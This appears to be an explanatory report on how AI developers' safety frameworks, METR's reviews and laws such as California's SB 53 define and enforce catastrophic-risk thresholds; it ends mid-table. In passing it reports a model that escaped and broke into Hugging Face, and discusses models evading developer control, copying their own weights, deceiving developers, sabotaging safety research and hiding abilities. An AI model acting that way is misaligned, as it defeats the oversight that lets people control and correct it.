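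Anthropic gives the ratings in words. It first rated the risk from misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend, as "very low", and raised the rating to "low" in August 2026. Readers can infer that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or risen a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would withdraw a model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, examined one of the "very low" ratings in detail. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk of it automating any kind of research was very low. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed little risk from automated research, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

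Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support this argument because the model's scores were close to the maximum. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were well placed to notice what the model could not do because they used it in their own work. But one changed answer would shift the result by about six percentage points, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model.

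METR could accept the conclusion because it also had other evidence, including early results from a test called MirrorCode and its own experience with the model. Anthropic's rating may well have been correct. The review shows that a company can reach a correct rating without giving outsiders enough evidence to believe it.

### Had Anthropic's progress doubled?

METR's later review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had far better evidence, but the public can see much less of it. Researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI.

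Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold requires the pace of progress to double, partly because of AI. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

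If the old rate would have added 10 points to the index in a year, the threshold of a doubling would be 20 points. The new rate would add about 19, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 28. This evidence would not be enough if Anthropic had to prove that progress had doubled, or if it had to rule out a doubling, as in the precautionary cases of 2025.

The estimate also depends on which models the researchers count. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate had barely changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider using public data could therefore reach a different determination from someone inside the company.

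Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The report does not quite establish this, even if the true figure is above two, because METR compared the new rate with the rate before October 2025, which may not be the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without significant help from AI.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. Those who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Even if the estimates were accurate, the gap between a 12-fold gain in individual work and a roughly twofold gain in overall progress would show why Anthropic warns against equating the two.

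Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

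His argument is serious, because publishing the evidence could make the danger worse. But withholding it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it free access to their models. That makes METR more independent than a paid consultant, but it still needs the companies' cooperation for this kind of research.

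### What followed from Anthropic's determination

Anthropic's position changed within days of METR's report. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026, it filed a second amendment saying it had determined that it met the threshold. It cited its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations of future models, but not its observations of current models.

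A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In it, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns how fast Anthropic expects its research to advance. Someone who read only the system card could easily have missed that Anthropic as a whole had crossed a threshold.

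Anthropic based the determination on its expectations, so it did not have to decide whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. It also acted earlier than if it had waited for proof.

The news spread more widely the following week. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before the share sale. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage.

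In 2025, "activated" meant that the ASL-3 safeguards had come into force, but it does not mean that safeguards have come into force under Anthropic's current policy. That policy lists capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, which describes what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. Anthropic had already dropped its pause pledge in February, so meeting the threshold did not require it to stop developing or releasing models.

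On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 20 days after the determination and addressed a closely related worry, so the threshold may have contributed to it.

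There is less reason to think the policy required it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent actions as "voluntary and unilateral" and as first steps towards laws he would like to see. He proposes five principles for them, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

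Pausing general release also does little by itself to reduce the danger this threshold is meant to detect. METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration, and Anthropic's researchers can keep using those models during a pause. To slow the acceleration, the company would have to limit how it uses AI in its own research.

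## How have the definitions and thresholds been rewritten?

A revision makes a framework stricter if the developer must act in more cases or do more when it acts, and looser if the developer must act in fewer cases or do less. A revision can also make the text clearer without changing what it requires. Developers often describe their changes as clarifications, but some of these changes also ruled out the easier way of reaching a threshold.

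### The size of a catastrophe

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces these figures with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet the first description but might not meet the second.

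In April 2025, OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with "thousands". The new wording is more precise and easier to apply, but it excludes a disaster with 600 victims, which most readers would have counted as "many".

| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars (September 2023) | The "most severe potential harms", with no figures (July 2026) | Less clear, and probably looser |
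| OpenAI | "Many individuals" (December 2023) | Thousands killed or gravely injured (April 2025) | Clearer, but looser for disasters with hundreds of victims |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds for severe harm only | Adds thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm in some areas (April 2026) | Stricter, but no clearer |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from specified causes (August 2025) | At least whatever California's law covers, which starts above 50 people killed or seriously injured (December 2025) | Stricter for most physical attacks, less certain for cyberattacks that people direct |

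xAI lowered its figure when it adopted a legal definition as its minimum. A poisoning that killed 70 people and did little economic damage fell short in August 2025 but would count under the December text.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Five of the eight revisions to Anthropic's policy changed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Version | What a model had to do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
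| 2.0 (October 2024) | Significantly advance AI development | Stricter, because the threshold was new |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Upper level: dramatically accelerate progress | Clearer |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Looser, because the lower level disappeared |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Clearer, but excludes the easier reading |
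| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, but AI that only makes up for a slowdown does not count | Clearer, but excludes another way of reaching the threshold |

Version 3.0 removed the lower level just as Anthropic's models were getting close to it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached the level, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Version 3.0 also removed this requirement.

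The timing looks bad, but Anthropic kept some of the analysis. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 also added sabotage as a category of danger and introduced regular risk reports. But Anthropic can conclude in a risk report that the risk is high, whereas in an affirmative case it had to show how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

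In April, Anthropic described version 3.1 as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog, it concedes that it made "some substantive changes" to the threshold to better reflect the original intent. The difference is large. If doubling researchers' productivity had been enough to meet the threshold, Anthropic would probably have met it well before November 2026, even if its employees' estimate of a 12-fold gain was several times too high.

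The July revision took effect a week before the date covered by Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the same report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

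The July wording probably did not determine the outcome, because it excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown, and here overall progress had sped up. Still, by METR's later calculation, Anthropic's models were within about 2% of the threshold when the company was editing it.

### Rules for security and testing

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

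Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats its security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. After the change, it no longer required Anthropic to protect a model's weights against a skilled engineer acting alone, or against a less skilled employee under a government's control.

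The revision loosened the standard, although Anthropic called it minor. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

That is a reasonable argument about which route is more likely, but it leaves out how permanent a theft would be. Although Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it finds one, it could not recall weights that an employee had posted online.

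Anthropic had loosened several other rules in October 2024, after reviewing the policy's first year. Besides the late evaluations, it found that its tests in one area were not designed to provide the policy's sixfold safety buffer, which was meant to give warning while a model was still some way below a threshold. Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect its models. The new rule more accurately reflects what the tests can show, but it is much harder to breach.

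The same revision also weakened the rule on models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The first version automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached this threshold, while version 2.0 required more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections.

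Similarly, an outside critic argues in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the policy narrowed from "containment" in the first version, which included stopping a model from copying its own weights out of the company, to only security in version 2.0. The critic adds that the older text did not really address such self-copying at ASL-3 either, so the practical loss may have been small.

### The dropped pause pledge

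Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic removed this language in version 3.0.

It also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Protection against theft by states, for example, went from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy also specified safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, while the new one specifies them only for the next level. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

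Some promises to delay remain in an appendix to version 3.4. Most concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
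| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first promise would be hard to trigger, because competitors use their newest models internally before announcing them. A company in Anthropic's position could easily lead the field without clear evidence that it does. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement.

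Version 3.0 added new transparency measures in return. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of them, including one to launch several unconventional security projects. The regular risk reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, which could be dangerous before release.

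Anthropic has since tightened some rules for these reports and loosened others. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review, but thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one for the August report. Version 3.4 loosened a rule that Anthropic must share the unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It must now share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made this change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive.

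### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic's main argument is that a careful company pausing alone could make the world less safe, which it calls a collective action problem. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge before competition forced it to either pause or break its word.

The argument is strongest if a pause would not influence anyone else. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act together. A risk report that calls the risk unacceptably high but still justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect. If a pause made regulation or a joint slowdown even somewhat more likely, it could reduce total risk even if Anthropic fell behind.

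They also argue that because Anthropic believes companies cannot solve the problem separately, it is obliged to push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. He may be right, but without it, a company's voluntary restraint becomes more important as well as harder.

Anthropic's second argument is that the old policy discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed. Making the declaration cheaper should make it more honest.

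In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and Anthropic was about to sell shares and had to tell investors about its risks. Either the findings or the duty to inform investors could have led to the same declaration under the old policy. This approach also gives the public less protection, because a declaration requires less of the company.

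Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought losing the pledge mattered less than it seemed. They still expect the change to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, because breaking an explicit pledge would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene.

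They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, so the collective-action argument does not explain their absence.

The most personal objection comes from people who took the pledge at face value. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct readers who thought the pledge was binding despite the exception in its footnote. Karnofsky describes the old commitments as "implied", while others think they were firmer. People who relied on them have less reason to trust Anthropic's next promise, even if they accept everything it says about competition.

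Anthropic has still delayed some of its work since dropping the pledge. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei announced in a post on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if its safety and security had not improved enough by then. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the post.

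The postponement of training resembles the old pledge, since Anthropic intends to continue only when it is satisfied with its safeguards. But outsiders have no earlier commitment to point to if the company changes its mind in January. The new measures are also separate from the policy. On 12 November, two days after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, Zinner still linked to version 3.4 as the current text, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a later version by the end of the month.

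### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 revision reduced four levels of risk to two, which mostly simplified the framework's text. It also loosened the framework by removing persuasion and adding the clause on competitors.

Much of the 2023 text remained. OpenAI announced a further rewrite on 18 August 2026. According to Constantin, the company by then thought the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. The July break-in at Hugging Face had exposed a weakness in the if-then approach, in which a developer adds safeguards when a model becomes dangerous. The approach fails if the developer notices the danger too late. OpenAI was not using its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

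Three months later, OpenAI had changed its practices but apparently not the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI also believes that developers should now train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. These practices are stricter than the April 2025 framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at or heading towards the Critical level.

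However, a description of current practice is easier to abandon than a rule. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations, whereas the April 2025 framework gives the group a regular role in them. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for that framework by late November 2026, so its formal commitments were still those it had called outdated in August.

### Changes with little explanation

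Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI complain that some companies weakened commitments without clearly justifying the changes. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It published its reasons for excluding more insiders, abandoning the ASL tiers and dropping the pause pledge, so readers can dispute those reasons, but it explained other changes much less.

Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. It also removed any mention of cyber operations, which earlier versions had kept under assessment without setting a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text and suggest that Anthropic may have decided these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. thezvi understands that argument for cyberattacks but finds it odd that the August 2026 risk report omits them, and thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them.

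Anthropic gave only a general reason in the changelog for its May 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold, so the company's aims are hard to judge from that document. Comparing the new threshold with an older one gives some idea of the direction of the change. Anthropic also lists the change in its August risk report.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of state programmes with moderate resources. The current threshold covers smaller groups, such as a team with millions of dollars, but requires more from the model, which must "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. Suppose a model doubled the speed of a small state's weapons programme but could not replace the experts who ran it. It could well have reached the 2025 threshold but would probably fall short of the current one.

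Anthropic made this change in at least two steps, since version 3.0 had already separated novel weapons from known ones. It published a copy of the May revision with the changes marked. Anthropic does not state in the changelog whether it expected the new threshold to be easier or harder to reach.

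## How do laws define catastrophic risk, and do they make frameworks enforceable?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law sets a minimum level of harm that counts as catastrophic, which the Seoul commitments did not, but each developer still decides what to commit to in its framework.

### California's definition

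SB 53 applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains the full definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

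- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook's explanation of how to make a toxin therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the explanation is otherwise available only from a competitor's model. This is stricter than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause and helps to prevent risk creep.

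Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, they added several exemptions and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments brought its definition close to California's, including the lower threshold and the list of causes. Illinois passed its own bill, SB 315, in 2026. Some members of Congress want a single federal law instead, and one bipartisan draft would restrict state rules for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws.

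### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, where that impact can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than California's, since widespread discrimination could qualify even if no one died.

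The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They normally do this by setting measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

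These acceptance criteria come closer to a risk tolerance than anything in SB 53, and the word "measurable" should exclude the vaguest thresholds. Each signatory still chooses how much risk to accept, though a high level would be harder to justify.

The Code is formally voluntary. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission has indicated it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so signing gives these promises some legal weight. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

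### The power-grid attack under these laws

California's definition excludes even a blackout that kills 60 people and causes $2 billion in losses if hackers direct the attack themselves. New York's amended definition probably excludes it too.

Under California's law, a model that helps a person make a biological weapon can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, but a model that helps a person attack a power grid can do so only if it acts largely on its own. If hackers gave a model a single instruction and it then found the flaws, wrote the code and launched the attack by itself, a court might well find that this involved "no meaningful human oversight", even though people chose the target. As models do more of the work in cyberattacks, the law will cover more of these attacks without any amendment.

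In the EU, a model that could do this to a European grid would almost certainly pose a systemic risk, whether or not people directed it. But a signatory would then only have to assess the risk and compare it with the level it has decided to accept.

### What changes when a framework becomes binding

A developer that broke its framework before 2026 mainly risked its reputation. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" also faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

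California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company. However, California's total could exceed $1 million, because the law does not define what counts as a single violation. If a developer ran a model for 90 days without a promised safeguard, a court might count one violation or 90.

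A bigger limit is that SB 53 enforces whatever the developer wrote. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Suppose one company promises that an outside laboratory will test its safeguards before every release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. Both release similar models without an outside test. The first has broken the law, while the second can argue that its own tests were appropriate. The law therefore gives company lawyers a reason to prefer the vaguer promise.

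The law requires a framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. A developer must therefore address thresholds, but it can describe its approach to them without committing to a limit.

SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well a developer follows its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception doesn't cover violations of the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still have to pay a penalty.

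Developers can still rewrite those rules. If a change is material, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to let a company weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change up to a month later. But the duty to give a reason partly addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained changes.

The state also has to discover a violation before it can act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general. SB 53 does require developers to publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and it bars them from punishing safety staff who report violations. But it does not require an independent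 audit.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

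OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, the company said a High cyber rating required these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report's explanation was meant to clarify it.

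OpenAI needed the safeguards if a High cyber rating alone was enough to require them, but if the framework also required long-range autonomy, whether it needed them depended on the evidence about autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

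In 2025, OpenAI applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that they were needed. It was less cautious with GPT-5.3-Codex, omitting the disputed safeguards because its tests had not demonstrated autonomy.

The timing of OpenAI's explanation also weakens its defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original text was clear and said OpenAI should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project likewise argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity first. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it when they need to.

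The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No official finding on the complaint appears to have become public by the end of November 2026, so nobody knows how a court would read the disputed words. The case shows how unclear wording can protect a company even after its framework becomes binding. To win a penalty, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke the rule, and OpenAI could offer a reading under which it had not.

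### Anthropic's two documents

The Midas Project based its complaint on a framework that OpenAI wrote before SB 53 existed. A company can reduce this legal exposure by writing a separate document for the law, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework contains the commitments it makes to satisfy SB 53. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026, three months after the complaint.

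The attorney general could seek a penalty if Anthropic skipped a test promised in the compliance framework. If it failed to publish a risk report required only by its voluntary policy, it would have to answer to its board, staff and the public instead.

The attorney general might also try to enforce Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy arguably fits SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic could reply that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as California defines it. Either way, the ban on misleading statements would apply if Anthropic misrepresented, in the policy or its risk reports, how it manages the risks that the law covers.

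There is a good reason to keep the documents separate, since a company that could be fined for missing any goal would probably set less ambitious ones. The drawback is that Anthropic addresses the dangers it considers gravest mainly in the document with less legal force.

In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, Calvin describes Anthropic's compliance framework as weaker than its voluntary policy and claims that it "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If he is right, the state has little to enforce when Anthropic uses a dangerous model only inside the company. SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe how it manages the risk from internal use, but the description doesn't have to include any commitments.

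According to thezvi's summary of his reply, Dario Amodei defended the compliance framework and the February rewrite of the voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility. That defence is more convincing for the voluntary policy, because a compliance framework is meant to give the state something it can hold the company to.

### Suing under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had already called the break-in a "warning shot" and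 promised stronger safeguards.

These claims do not depend on what a company wrote in its framework, and the state does not have to show that more than 50 people could have died. The claims are also less predictable, because a developer cannot look up in advance how much testing is enough to avoid creating a public nuisance.

Older laws may also offer a stronger remedy. The penalty in SB 53 is a fine, but a court can sometimes order a company to stop what it is doing. In October, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight other states were asking a court to bar OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Whether states should keep the power to seek such orders became one of the main disputes about a bill Anthropic had drafted.

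### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

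Anthropic took the figures in its draft from California's SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess and describe. The draft would use them to determine when the government could intervene. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage would not be enough to allow intervention.

The word "imminent" could be an even greater obstacle. Suppose a model could cause the blackout that kills 60 people, and experts estimate a 1 in 20 chance that someone will use it this way over the next year. Many people would consider that risk intolerable, but the government might be unable to show that it was imminent unless it knew that an attack was about to happen. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a lower threshold, under which the government should be able to block models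 that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm".

In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin objected to two other parts of the draft. The government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer. The draft also appeared to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves. Calvin concluded that the draft would leave the public less protected than it is under existing law.

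According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, the company had argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, held the draft to that standard and thought it was weaker than those proposals and, in places, than existing state laws.

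Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. He also saw a case for limiting the government's emergency powers if the executive branch might abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a court's approval would give a company some protection against a politically motivated order. The need for that protection does not explain why the risk must be imminent, since a judge could also decide whether a risk was significant.

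In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and that it was probably time to reconsider the figures. He also defended parts of the draft that respond to the year's incidents. Under these provisions, a court could halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

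That reporting rule would probably cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in even if nobody died. thezvi welcomes the power over internal use but argues that the government should be able to suspend a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He considers a mistaken delay more dangerous than a mistaken suspension because some AI disasters could be irreversible.

### Amodei's reply

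Amodei answered Calvin in a long post, mostly about whether Anthropic takes safety seriously in general. By thezvi's account, he took responsibility for the draft bill as one of several things that could have been handled better. He argued that these mistakes mattered less than the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models from February to June. These examples are evidence of the company's motives, but they don't show that the draft set the right conditions for stopping a model.

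His 30 November proposals come closer to answering the critics' objections. The table compares them with the October draft, using the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| | October draft | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| When could the government block a model? | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
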